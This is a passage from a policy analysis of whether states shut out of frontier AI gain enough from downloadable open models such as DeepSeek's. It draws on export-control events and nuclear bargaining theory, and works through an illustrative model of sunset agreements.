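The period around R1 looks exceptional. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks discussed earlier, the lag of open models was shortest around January 2025 and then grew. This is what Amodei predicted for a new method that was still cheap to scale up. Another possible explanation is that open developers tuned their models more heavily to public tests in that period.

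It is harder to tell why sixteen months passed between V3 and V4. A shortage of chips could explain the wait, but so could a failed training run or a decision to keep improving V3. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei showed V4 running on Ascend, Huawei's own chips, from the day the model came out. That matters for serving customers, but a model can run on chips that could not have trained it. CAISI ran V4 on American chips without difficulty, so its results are not evidence of how well Huawei's chips perform.

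V4 regained some of DeepSeek's price advantage. It was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

Many people have tried DeepSeek's models. Scientific American reported in September 2025 that R1 was the most popular open-weight model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, with 10.9 million downloads. According to NIST, downloads of all DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Downloads are a poor measure of use, however, because one copy on a server can serve thousands of people, and a developer may download a model, try it once and delete it.

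### What one company can show about smaller states

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours export controls, called DeepSeek "a single data point" and argued that the real test is whether a country can sustain a whole AI industry. The first objection is weaker now that Moonshot and Z.ai have also published strong models. But all three companies recruit in China and sell to its huge market, and DeepSeek had thousands of advanced chips before the rules changed. A country with a few hundred chips and no comparable companies can't infer much from their success about what it could build itself.

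Going by DeepSeek's chip-hours, a university in an excluded state with 100 H800s would need more than three years to train V3 from scratch, assuming the work could be divided among the chips without loss. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 would take about two months, and V3 is free to download. A small state could therefore add a skill to an existing model long before it could train its own.

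DeepSeek thus matters to most excluded states more as a supplier than as an example. Its engineers wrote their own code to control how the H800 moves data, which few people can do, but a state can use or adapt the model without repeating that work. In the earlier formula, DeepSeek's releases raised D, the value of what a state gets through diffusion alone, for every country with enough chips to run them. That gain depended on DeepSeek's decision to publish, in which excluded states had no say.

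## Is access to last year's AI enough for states that are shut out?

A state that runs a free DeepSeek model has roughly what the leading American companies had eight months earlier. Whether that is enough depends on what the state wants AI for. *Absolute capability* is what a state can do with the AI it has, and *relative capability* is how that compares with what the leaders can do. Better free models raise a state's absolute capability every year but may not raise its relative capability, because the leaders improve too.

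### Uses where the level counts and uses where rank counts

Health, education and most public services depend mainly on absolute capability, because a patient who gets the right diagnosis loses nothing if a hospital in Boston has better software. Poorer states often talk about such uses. In GZERO Media's *How can we fix the AI divide?*, India's ambassador to the UN, Parvathaneni Harish, speaks of helping farmers diagnose crops, widening access to healthcare and offering services in many languages.

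Armies and companies that sell AI, like financial traders, depend on how their AI compares with their rivals'. The same is mostly true of cyber defence. According to Kapoor and Zutshi, two Indian commentators, India asked Anthropic for access to its Mythos model to study how such systems could help protect Indian banks and telephone networks, and American export controls then disrupted that access. An older model would still find many flaws in a bank's software, but an attacker with a newer one might find those it missed.

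Some dangers depend on AI reaching a fixed level of capability. If AI above a certain level can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the danger begins when the amateur gets AI of that level, however far ahead the leaders are by then. Classifying dangers this way is a rough judgement, not a published finding.

| Use of AI | What counts most | What a year-old model provides |
|---|---|---|
| Health, education, public services | Level | Most of the benefit, for people who can reach it |
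| Running a firm that sells at home | Level | Most of the benefit |
| Exporting goods or services | Both | Lower costs, though rivals' costs may fall faster |
| Selling AI itself | Rank | Cheap products, and little of the top of the market |
| Cyber defence | Mostly rank | Protection against attackers with equal or older tools |
| Military balance | Rank | Parity with neighbours who have the same model |
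| Making biological weapons | Threshold | The danger itself, once a model is good enough |

A state's rank also depends on which rivals it is measured against. India's generals compare their forces with those of Pakistan and China, not America's, so India's lag behind China matters more than its lag behind the American frontier. If India and Pakistan both download the same model, neither gains an advantage over the other.

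### From "nuclear apartheid" to "digital colony"

Some governments object to being ranked below other states, whatever they would use AI for. India made a similar complaint about nuclear weapons in 1998. After it tested five nuclear devices that May, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. His article, *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), described the world's unequal standards of security as "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". Five countries kept nuclear weapons and protected their allies with them, while telling India to do without.

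Singh's main grievance was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had a fixed term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, which in his view made an unequal arrangement permanent. The treaty had never promised nuclear weapons to the members that lacked them, so its end date was not the kind of sunset an AI agreement would promise. The extension is still an awkward precedent for anyone offering such a sunset, because the members could have let the restrictions lapse and chose not to.

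Some doubted that India was fighting inequality. The magazine Himal Southasian argued that the "principled" case had nothing to do with the tests and that India had been safer in 1998 than a decade before. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributed the decision to "a widespread public thirst for international recognition" and a consensus that the weapons were essential to security. An appeal to fairness can therefore be sincere and also serve a government that wants the technology for itself.

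Leaders who complain about AI mostly use other words. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, warned that monopolies and controls would make AI "an exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, according to Parwaz Radio's *China's Premier takes aim at AI 'Monopoly' as US effort quickens*. A year later, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) spoke of preventing "new historical injustice in AI" and opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Xi did not name the United States, but the second phrase fits its export controls.

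In India, the fear is of dependence on foreign AI. Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, warned in November that foreign models could make the country a digital colony, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). He has an interest in the warning because he sells the domestic alternative, but others share his concern. Rai reports in *India's high-stakes push for sovereign AI faces funding, infra hurdles* that some executives compare the risk to the East India Company, and that critics fear Indians will become "unpaid interns" whose data trains other people's systems.

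African leaders have made both complaints. The Rwandan president, Paul Kagame, said in 2025 that Africa must not be "once again playing catch up" (allAfrica's *Africa Must Not Miss the AI Revolution, Summit Hears*). In September 2026 Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the UN Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" (The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026)). CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* summarises a joint statement by civil society groups that blamed "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations".

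The Chinese leaders object to controls, and free Chinese models help other countries get around American controls. The Indian and African speakers object mainly to depending on foreign suppliers, and a country that runs its services on Chinese models still depends on a foreign supplier.

### Which complaints diffusion answers

Diffusion resolves the simplest complaint, that a country has no useful AI at all. A further complaint is that a country has AI only with someone else's permission.

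On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). ThePrint's *India’s best defence against an AI cut-off is a coalition* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic instead shut off both models for every customer (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. By then US officials had assured India that its access to advanced AI would continue (OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026)).

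India regained access in under three weeks, but it had learned that it could lose access in an afternoon. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, said that everyone who uses AI would now expect the same security worries about future OpenAI and Google models.

Downloading a model solves part of this problem, but the user still needs someone's consent to get the next version. For the strongest Chinese models, users could soon also need Beijing's consent, under the export licences it proposed in October. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the thresholds, which include 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's ten best models. The largest known Chinese training runs used about a fifth of that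 compute, but if meeting any one threshold is enough to require a licence, the size threshold would already cover the four Chinese models above two trillion parameters.

The draft exempts weights that are already public, and China's commerce ministry says it would clear open-source releases immediately on filing, so the rule may change little at first. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply but is not doing so. The ministry would also leave online services outside the controls. Foreign users could then rent China's best models but might have to wait for a copy of the weights, which is the dependence Indian critics complain of.

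The spread of AI capability does not directly give countries a say in how AI is governed. Being able to download a model does not let a country help write the standards for it. The fullest request for such a say is in the *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) by the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries. It asks that developing countries have an equal voice in AI rules and a part in setting standards, safety approaches and tests.

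Status is harder to gain from last year's AI. Singh wrote that being a nuclear-armed state is "not, in actuality, a conferment", and that India had made itself one by testing. On that view, a state needs only the capability, not a promise. But a bomb of a 1945 design still makes a state nuclear-armed, while a country has to keep up with new models to stay in the leading group in AI. Downloading older models will therefore not give it the standing that India got from its tests.

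### Who uses AI now

In much of the world, people are held back by problems such as a lack of electricity rather than by the age of the AI model. Lisa Monaco of Microsoft said at the event GZERO Media reported on in March 2026 that more than 700 million people lack electricity and that AI use is growing about twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South. Microsoft sells AI services, and she did not say how it got these figures. A panel of scientists advising the UN similarly warned in July that uneven adoption and investment could worsen inequality, according to The News International's *UN issues stark warning as rapid AI growth may worsen global inequality* (2026).

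India is far ahead of most poorer countries. It is Anthropic's second-largest market, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. But Rai reports that India produces nearly 20% of the world's data and has less than 5% of the world's AI computing power.

Price matters more in poor countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, put the cost of moderate monthly use of a leading model at about $18, based on a million tokens in and a million out with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That was roughly 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia.

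The price of a given ability has fallen 5x to 10x a year. Even at 5x, Ethiopia's 17% would fall to 3.4% after one year and 0.7% after two, a large gain for a patient or a schoolchild. But the newest models have been getting more expensive.

### Is a rising level worth more than rank?

Poor countries have a strong case for being content with last year's AI. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over the next decade under the right circumstances, according to The Straits Times. That is only about 0.4% a year, but the region would be better off wherever it ranks in AI. The World Bank is much more hopeful, saying developing countries could fit a century's development into a decade if they act fast on power, connectivity and skills. Both forecasts depend more on infrastructure and schooling than on who has the best model.

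Shah and Raman (2026), in *Govt's AI strategy problem*, make the same case for India, arguing that its firms "will not be harmed by not having access to frontier models". The newest models can cost thousands of dollars in a few hours, and one of the two writers is building a service that analyses millions of Indian court orders with older and open-source models because they are cheaper. They add that India became a software exporter with technology that others had invented. Its economy grew even though the United States refused to sell it a Cray supercomputer in the late 1980s and put controls on encryption in the 1990s.

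India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in February that smaller models could serve over 90% of uses (BestMediaInfo's *Vaishnaw outlines India’s five-layer AI stack*). He gave this estimate while promoting India's own small models, so it is partly a sales pitch.

The main objection is that the rewards may go to whoever is first. Dennis and colleagues note that the first to deploy a new system can capture markets and diplomatic leverage. They also fear that AI could take away poorer countries' advantage in labour-intensive work.

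This could happen to India's $315 billion outsourcing industry. Suppose a programming job takes 100 hours, and an hour costs $20 in India and $50 in the United States. The Indian firm charges $2,000 and the American one $5,000. Then the Indian firm gets a year-old model that cuts the job to 60 hours, and the American firm gets a new one that cuts it to 30. The prices become $1,200 and $1,500, so the Indian firm's price advantage shrinks from $3,000 to $300. If the newest model cuts the job to 20 hours, the American firm charges $1,000 and wins the contract, even though the Indian engineers work faster than before. The hourly rates and job times are invented, and the example leaves out the cost of the models. Including it would favour the Indian firm.

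Shah and Raman's history doesn't settle this, because a supercomputer did not compete with Indian programmers for work. Ian Bremmer, who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, offers India a better defence. He told Rai that as intelligence gets cheaper, things used with it, such as energy, manufacturing and the ability to use AI in the physical world, will become more valuable. A country with those could gain from AI that others invented.

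A simple formula shows how far the answer depends on the mixture of uses. Let

v = L − r × F

where L is the level of the state's AI, F is the level of the leader's, and r runs from 0 (only the level counts) to 1 (only the gap counts). It is an illustration and comes from no published model. On Ho and colleagues' scale the frontier gains 0.55 units a year, or 5.5 in ten years. A state that downloads models and stays equally far behind gains 5.5 as well, so v rises by 5.5 × (1 − r). It is better off unless r is exactly 1.

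A state that trains its own models on a fixed amount of compute gains only about 3 units in ten years, so v changes by 3 − 5.5r, which is negative when r is above about 0.55. The same models would therefore be a success for a health ministry and a defeat for a general. Only the direction of the result is very informative, because the units come from a test scale and don't measure welfare.

### What only a kept promise can deliver

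Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distinguish benefits that reach other countries passively, through markets, from those shared deliberately. Dennis and colleagues divide deliberate sharing into three kinds: the resources for making AI, access to finished systems, and money from AI profits or taxes. They accept that deliberate sharing "may be redundant" if AI spreads widely anyway, which is the same reasoning behind the argument that sunsets on AI restrictions are moot.

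But some benefits don't spread by themselves.

| What a promise could give | What diffusion supplies | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A legal right to train large models | Cheaper training, but no permission | The state may lack money or staff |
| A reliable supply of chips | Smuggled, rented or weaker chips | Sellers may serve richer buyers first |
| Current models | Models from some months ago | Companies may still refuse a country |
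| Safety knowledge | Published research | Leaders may hide what reveals weaknesses |
| A say in the rules | Nothing | Larger states may outvote or ignore it |

A sunset may provide less access than it seems to. Ending a ban allows the state to buy chips, but it does not oblige Nvidia to sell them or make them affordable. Companies also choose their customers. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria from their services. An agreement that only lifts restrictions would leave these exclusions in place, so the value A in the earlier formula depends on whether the promise covers supply as well as permission.

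The legal right to train AI models matters only to states with the engineers and data centres to use it. Cheaper methods might let a university in Jakarta afford a training run that a treaty forbids, but it would have to work in secret, without foreign partners or openly bought chips. Legal permission would therefore still help Indonesia a good deal.

Incumbents could share safety knowledge and grant a say in the rules on the day of signing, so the excluded state would not have to wait years to find out whether they would keep their word. Dennis and colleagues mention that the British AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) was already developing ways to share its test results with partners abroad. Such knowledge would help a state that relies on open models, since testers easily got DeepSeek's models to answer malicious requests.

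Money can make up for some of what a state loses by being behind. Dennis and colleagues point out that cash is more flexible than computing power or software, since a government can spend it on whatever it lacks. But they explain that few governments would count on receiving it, because in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. They also warn that if leading states withdraw any shared benefit after a country has planned around it, that country may end up more vulnerable than before.

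### China

China doesn't need anyone's promise to get last year's AI, because its own companies publish much of it. It also has voice and status, now that Trump calls it one of the world's two leading AI powers. But it lacks the best chips and the machines that make them, and it cares how it ranks against other countries in nearly every use of AI, from weapons to cloud services. A kept promise to lift the chip controls would be worth more to China than any other item in the table because better chips would improve its rank, and Washington would be reluctant to keep the promise for the same reason.

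China also gains when other countries feel excluded. Xi announced in his July speech that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had begun work in Shanghai. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Fortune (2026) that the new body could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, which would give each country eight a year if 125 countries shared them equally.

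### A middle power

India has joined Pax Silica, betting that being America's partner will keep it supplied. The June order put that bet in doubt, since Anthropic cut off partners and rivals alike. According to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, the Indian government then began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control. The Next Web reports proposals for an annual fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion), half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

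India already offers its startups and researchers 38,000 graphics processors at low rates, enough for the small models Vaishnaw has in mind but not for frontier models. Last year's AI will probably serve India's schools and farms well, but it leaves the country exposed in cyber defence, outsourcing and its rivalry with China. The promise of current models and steady chip supply has real value in those areas.

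France is one of the five nuclear states whose privilege Singh attacked, but in AI it is excluded. The EU gets about 70% of its cloud computing from elsewhere, according to Fortune (2026). France does have a serious AI company, Mistral, so it could make use of a legal right to train sooner than most excluded states could. France is also used to helping write international rules, so a treaty it had no part in writing might offend it more than the lag in access would harm it.

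ThePrint's writer recommends that India help lead a coalition of countries against another cut-off. Mistral and Sarvam already work together in a group that Nvidia set up to build open models. A coalition could share costs and bargain for better terms, but its members would still need chips that the United States can withhold.

### A low-income state

Ethiopia would gain little from a right to train frontier models ten years from now. Its government, like most in Africa, wants control over AI, and the African Union's Peace and Security Council met in Addis Ababa in April to discuss how to assert it. The Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty* argues that these ambitions will not be realised without massive investment in power, connectivity and computing.

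For now, a free model helps mainly the Ethiopians who have electricity, a connection and a device. The spread of free models therefore does less for Ethiopia than for India, and the same would be true of a sunset that only let the two countries buy newer models. A power line or a cheap data plan would do more for an Ethiopian clinic than a model eight months newer. The South Centre said in its statement that access without the capability to use it "does not amount to inclusion", and asked for a global fund to pay for infrastructure.

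Rank in AI capability still matters to a country like Ethiopia, because its exporters compete on low wages and automation abroad could undercut them. Capability thresholds matter too. Dennis and colleagues expect that poorer countries might suffer more if somebody used AI to release a dangerous pathogen, because they have fewer resources to respond. While the restrictions last, they protect Ethiopia from that and block very little that it could otherwise afford to do.

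## How does expected diffusion change what excluded states will accept?

A government deciding whether to sign an agreement that restricts AI has to compare signing with what it can expect if it refuses, which bargaining theorists call its *outside option*. Cheaper training and free models improve an excluded state's outside option, so the incumbents have to offer it more. These developments also make signing less risky, because the state has something to fall back on if the incumbents never lift the restrictions.

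Most of the relevant theory concerns war and nuclear weapons, so much of what follows about AI is inference from it.

### Why a deal that suits both sides can fail

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division would usually leave both better off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that they hide their strength or bluff about how far they would go. Another is the commitment problem, in which states can't credibly promise to keep a deal. This can lead to war even when each side knows everything about the other.

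Fearon's example is July 1914, when German leaders feared that Russia was becoming too strong. Russia might have liked to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but nothing would have held it to that promise once it was stronger. A declining state may therefore attack because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later. This mistrust would exist even if both governments understood each other's motives perfectly.

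Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this kind of failure. Two sides share a benefit every year. Each can use force to lock in a certain amount, which is its outside option, but force destroys some of the benefit. Neither side will accept less than it could lock in. Bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

where M₁ and M₂ are the amounts that the two sides can lock in, B is the value of everything there is to share, and δ is how much a benefit in the next period counts compared with one now. The left side measures how much stronger side 1 becomes in one period, and the right side is what the two save by not fighting. If side 1's strength grows by more than the saving, side 2 does better by acting before the shift. In the simplest case, where both sides are patient and a war would destroy a tenth of the prize, an increase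 of just over 11 percentage points in side 1's chance of winning is enough.

This condition depends on how fast the shift happens. If the same total shift is spread over many periods, each step may be smaller than the saving, and the two sides can keep adjusting their deal peacefully.

An AI sunset involves two promises that are hard to keep. The incumbents promise to lift the restrictions, and the excluded state promises to stay within the limits, although diffusion may later make it strong enough to do well outside them. Diffusion makes the incumbents' promise less important to the excluded state and the excluded state's promise less reliable.

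The length of an agreement also affects what excluded states will accept. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) argues that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, agreements are easier to enforce but may be harder to reach, because each state holds out for better terms. By that reasoning, an excluded state would haggle less over a five-year restriction than over a permanent one. A sunset could therefore help the incumbents persuade a state to sign even if it doubts they will honour the sunset.

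### How nuclear bargaining works when the bomb may spread

In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) modelled two states that bargain while a new weapon spreads. State A already has the weapon. They take turns making offers, one per round, and the side receiving an offer accepts it, rejects it or attacks. If there is no war, B has some chance of getting the weapon before the next round. Once B has it, B demands better terms and A concedes them.

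A expects this, so it asks for compensation in advance. The most B can offer is everything in dispute until the weapon arrives. If that isn't enough, A attacks. War is therefore more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting.

An invented example shows how much the likelihood of B getting the weapon matters. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 90% while only A has the weapon and 50% once B has it too, war costs each side a tenth of the stake in every round, and each round counts for 90% as much as the one before. On their formula, A attacks only if B's chance of getting the weapon is above about 11% a round. If B getting the weapon reduced A's chance of winning by less than the two sides' combined cost of war, which is 20 points here, A would never attack.

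Bas and Coe show that when B gets closer to a weapon over time, A has a reason to wait, since it can put off war until B is nearly there. But B may succeed sooner than A expected. Bas and Coe think this partly explains why President Truman did nothing to stop the Soviet bomb, because Washington expected the Soviet Union to take much longer than it did. Because A waits until B is close, B also has a reason to hide its progress. In a later model in which the leader sees the follower's work only imperfectly, they find that chance can produce surprise acquisitions, crises and possibly preventive wars fought by mistake.

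A follower can also trade its restraint for concessions. Spaniel's *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (2019) models a state that can build nuclear weapons at a cost. The state doesn't build if its rival can credibly threaten war to stop it, or if building costs too much. Otherwise, the rival immediately offers concessions equal in value to the weapons programme, and the state accepts them.

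For example, a programme might bring a state gains of 10 and cost 6 to build. The state would accept concessions worth 4 instead of building, and its rival, which would otherwise lose 10, would save 6. If the rival stopped making concessions, the state would start building and the saving would disappear, so the rival keeps making them.

This works only while the state can still build. In *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, Spaniel (2016) found that if a state expects to lose that ability, its rival cannot credibly promise to keep making concessions, so the state may build while it can. He also found that making nuclear weapons more expensive to build often leaves both sides better off. Presumably some states then accept a deal instead of paying for a programme.

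Bas and Coe, in *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (2018), conclude that states make deals either when a nuclear programme is rudimentary or when it seems close to success, but not in between. A late deal has to be more generous, and the leading state enforces it by threatening immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A state that expects a generous late deal will refuse an early one. They tested these predictions on the history of nuclear deals and found support.

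In Bas and Coe's model, a deal is possible only if costly conflict would occur without it. In Spaniel's, the rival offers concessions in return for restraint even when it would not go to war. The difference matters for AI because nobody is likely to fight Indonesia over a data centre. If Bas and Coe are right, the incumbents would have no reason to offer Indonesia concessions for its restraint unless they were prepared to punish its refusal. If Spaniel is right, they would offer them whenever Indonesia could plausibly build something that would harm them more than the concessions would.

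These models include only two states, but a treaty needs many members. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the United States and the Soviet Union kept nuclear weapons from spreading widely only by jointly coercing some states, which was feasible because most others complied voluntarily as part of a grand bargain. Coe and Vaynman found support for their theory in how the superpowers reacted to states that stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty or broke it.

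### Which of these results apply to AI

The United States and China could together win most countries' compliance with modest benefits and put pressure on the few that refused. Diffusion would make that harder by improving what every country could get without an agreement, so more countries would refuse and the two powers would have more states to coerce. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) also points out that the inspections that now police nuclear technology apply largely to regional powers, and that the great powers have not accepted anything as intrusive. Excluded states might not accept intrusive monitoring of AI if the incumbents exempted themselves.

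Spaniel's warning about losing the ability to build applies here. An excluded state that sent its engineers abroad and gave up its data centres to join could not retaliate if the incumbents failed to lift the restrictions as promised. If it kept training researchers and running permitted models, it could threaten to leave. The incumbents would then have a reason to keep their promise, as long as they would lose something if it left.

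In Spaniel's model, the state's outside option is a programme of its own, but most excluded states depend on foreign companies to publish models. If a treaty between the United States and China stopped publication, these states would lose much of their bargaining power even though they had not signed it.

Military threats would work less well against AI than against a weapons programme. A government can bomb a data centre or cut off its chip supply, but it can't destroy a model that thousands of people have already copied. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that software and data are easy to copy, share and steal, and that ordinary people use AI on ordinary devices, so a non-proliferation regime may work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons. They add that governments can still use supply-chain chokepoints.

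AI models also become outdated, whereas a state that builds a crude bomb remains a nuclear power. As long as the frontier keeps moving, an old model that reaches an excluded state doesn't durably shift the balance of power, so the incumbents have less reason to prevent its spread. If a treaty froze the frontier, each capability that reached an excluded state would permanently close part of the gap. A strict cap could therefore make the incumbents fear diffusion more than they did before signing.

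It is hard to know how soon an excluded state will catch up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) stress in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore honestly disagree about how much a promised sunset is worth. If an excluded state expects to catch up in three years and the incumbents expect it to take eight, an offer the incumbents consider generous may seem insulting to the excluded state.

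Some writers have applied these theories to AI, mainly to rivalry between leading powers. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, argues that commitment problems, more than bluffing, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* likewise warns that states may fear being overtaken, and Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that is six months behind and closes a fixed share of the gap every month. Rendall and colleagues also mention the possibility that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments. That would make a promised sunset easier to believe, but a state can hardly rely on it when deciding whether to sign now.

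### A worked example

In this illustrative example, which comes from no published model, full access to frontier AI is worth 1 a year to an excluded state. The state discounts the future at 10% a year, so a benefit t years away counts for e^(−0.1t) of its value. Permanent full access is then worth 10 if it starts today and 10e^(−1), or 3.68, if it starts in year 10.

The agreement has a sunset in year 10, and the incumbents honour it with probability p. If the state refuses to join, diffusion gives it partial access, worth 0.6 a year, from year D onwards. If it joins, it goes without that access until year 10. If the incumbents then break their promise, the state leaves and falls back on the same partial access.

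Joining is worth

3.68p + 0.6 × 3.68 × (1 − p) = 2.21 + 1.47p

and refusing is worth

0.6 × 10 × e^(−0.1D) = 6e^(−0.1D).

Even if the promise is certain to be kept, joining is worth no more than 3.68. Refusing is worth more than that if D is less than about 4.9 years, so the incumbents would have to add something to the promise, such as money or earlier access, to persuade the state.

If D is between 4.9 and 10 years, the answer depends on whether the state believes the promise. The state joins if

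p > (6e^(−0.1D) − 2.21) / 1.47.

When D is 8 years, refusing is worth 2.70, and the state must believe that p is at least about 0.33 to accept. That threshold rises to 0.74 when D is 6 years and 0.97 when D is 5. Few governments would be that confident in any promise that falls due in a decade.

If diffusion would take more than 10 years to reach the excluded state (D > 10), the state gives up nothing by joining, because it would gain nothing from diffusion before the sunset. If the incumbents cheat, it ends up where it would have been after refusing. Any chance of full access is therefore enough for it to accept.

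Diffusion also insures an excluded state against a broken promise. If the state that expects diffusion in year 8 couldn't fall back on partial access after joining, perhaps because it had dismantled its AI industry, joining would be worth only 3.68p, and the state would need p to be at least 0.73 instead of 0.33. This fallback may also make the incumbents more likely to keep their word, because breaking the promise would withhold access worth only 0.4 a year from a state that gets the rest through diffusion, compared with 1 a year from a state with nothing to fall back on.

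The lower limit of 4.9 years depends on the other numbers in the example. For a sunset in year T, partial access worth a and a discount rate r, it is

T − ln(1/a) / r.

With a sunset in year 5, the limit falls to just below zero, so a five-year promise that the state fully believed would beat refusing even if diffusion arrived on the first day. This supports the five-year term that Finke recommends. Under a ten-year sunset, the limit would rise to about 9 years if diffusion gave the state 0.9 of full access, or to 7.4 years if a government facing an election discounted the future at 20%. Better diffusion and less patient governments both make a ten-year promise less useful.

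A state's decision depends only on how much it values each kind of AI access relative to the others. Ethiopia might value every kind at a tenth of what India does, and it would still make the same decision if it expected diffusion at the same time. But Ethiopia probably expects diffusion later, because it has fewer chips and engineers and less electricity. Its D would therefore be larger, and a weak promise might be enough to persuade it.

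### Adding sanctions and early benefits

Incumbents can punish states that refuse or reward states that join. Suppose they impose sanctions that reduce a refusing state's payoff by 0.1 a year until year 10. This lowers the present value of refusing by 0.63, to 6e^(−0.1D) − 0.63. The promise's credibility then decides whether the state joins when D is between 3.3 and 7.5 years, instead of between 4.9 and 10. If D is below 3.3 years, no promise is enough, and if it is above 7.5, the state joins even if it doesn't believe the promise.

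Benefits of 0.1 a year for members, such as cheap computing time or help with safety, shift the limits by the same amount. With both, the range is 1.9 to 5.5 years. The table shows the lowest p at which the state joins.

| Years until diffusion (D) | Promise alone | With sanctions or early benefits | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No promise is enough | No promise is enough | 0.98 |
| 4 | No promise is enough | 0.80 | 0.37 |
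| 6 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Benefits and sanctions have the same effect on a state's decision to join, but only sanctions can push it into an agreement that leaves it worse off than no agreement. A state that joined to avoid punishment has reason to leave as soon as the incumbents can no longer punish it. The incumbents pay for benefits whenever a state joins, but they pay for sanctions mainly when it refuses. Sanctions therefore look cheap if the incumbents expect nearly everyone to join, which fits Coe and Vaynman's point that coercion is affordable only when most states comply voluntarily.

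Yearly benefits also require less trust than a sunset. If the incumbents stop providing them in year 3, the state has lost three years of its outside option instead of ten. This is similar to Spaniel's arrangement, where concessions continue because stopping them would immediately hurt the side making them.

The easiest benefit to offer may be letting members keep what diffusion gives them. The example assumes the severe condition that a member gives up all partial access until the sunset. If a member could keep half of that access, the required p would halve. At 4 years, a promise with a p of 0.62 would then be enough, whereas under the original condition no promise was. If a member could keep all of it, joining would never be worse than refusing, and the sunset would be an added benefit.

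This may be the most important assumption in the example. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so D is close to zero for a state that can run them, and no promise could persuade it to give up those models for ten years. But most excluded states would give up very little under an agreement that only capped new training and let members download existing models, since few of them could train a frontier model anyway.

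### Why incumbents may hurry

Expected diffusion also gives the incumbents good reason to offer better terms now, because an excluded state will require more as diffusion gets closer. In the example, a state that expects diffusion in 8 years will accept a ten-year sunset if it thinks p is a third. Two years later, with diffusion only 6 years away, it would accept a new ten-year sunset only if it thought p was at least 0.74. Three years after that, no promise would be enough on its own. If the state still thought p was a third, the incumbents would have to add benefits worth 0.28 a year for the whole term.

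The excluded state might still prefer to wait, as Bas and Coe's work on deals suggests. In the example, waiting helps only if the incumbents later offer more than the state could get by refusing at that time. A state that could do real damage by leaving, as India perhaps could, might reasonably expect such an offer. Ethiopia probably couldn't do that much damage, so it would do better to accept an early offer.

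A state with some bargaining power also has reasons both to reveal and to hide its progress. If it appears close to catching up, the incumbents may offer more in exchange for its restraint. But they may also try to stop it, which is why Bas and Coe's follower hides its progress. AI developers usually publicise their models because they want customers, so governments will find it harder to hide progress in commercial AI than in secret military work.

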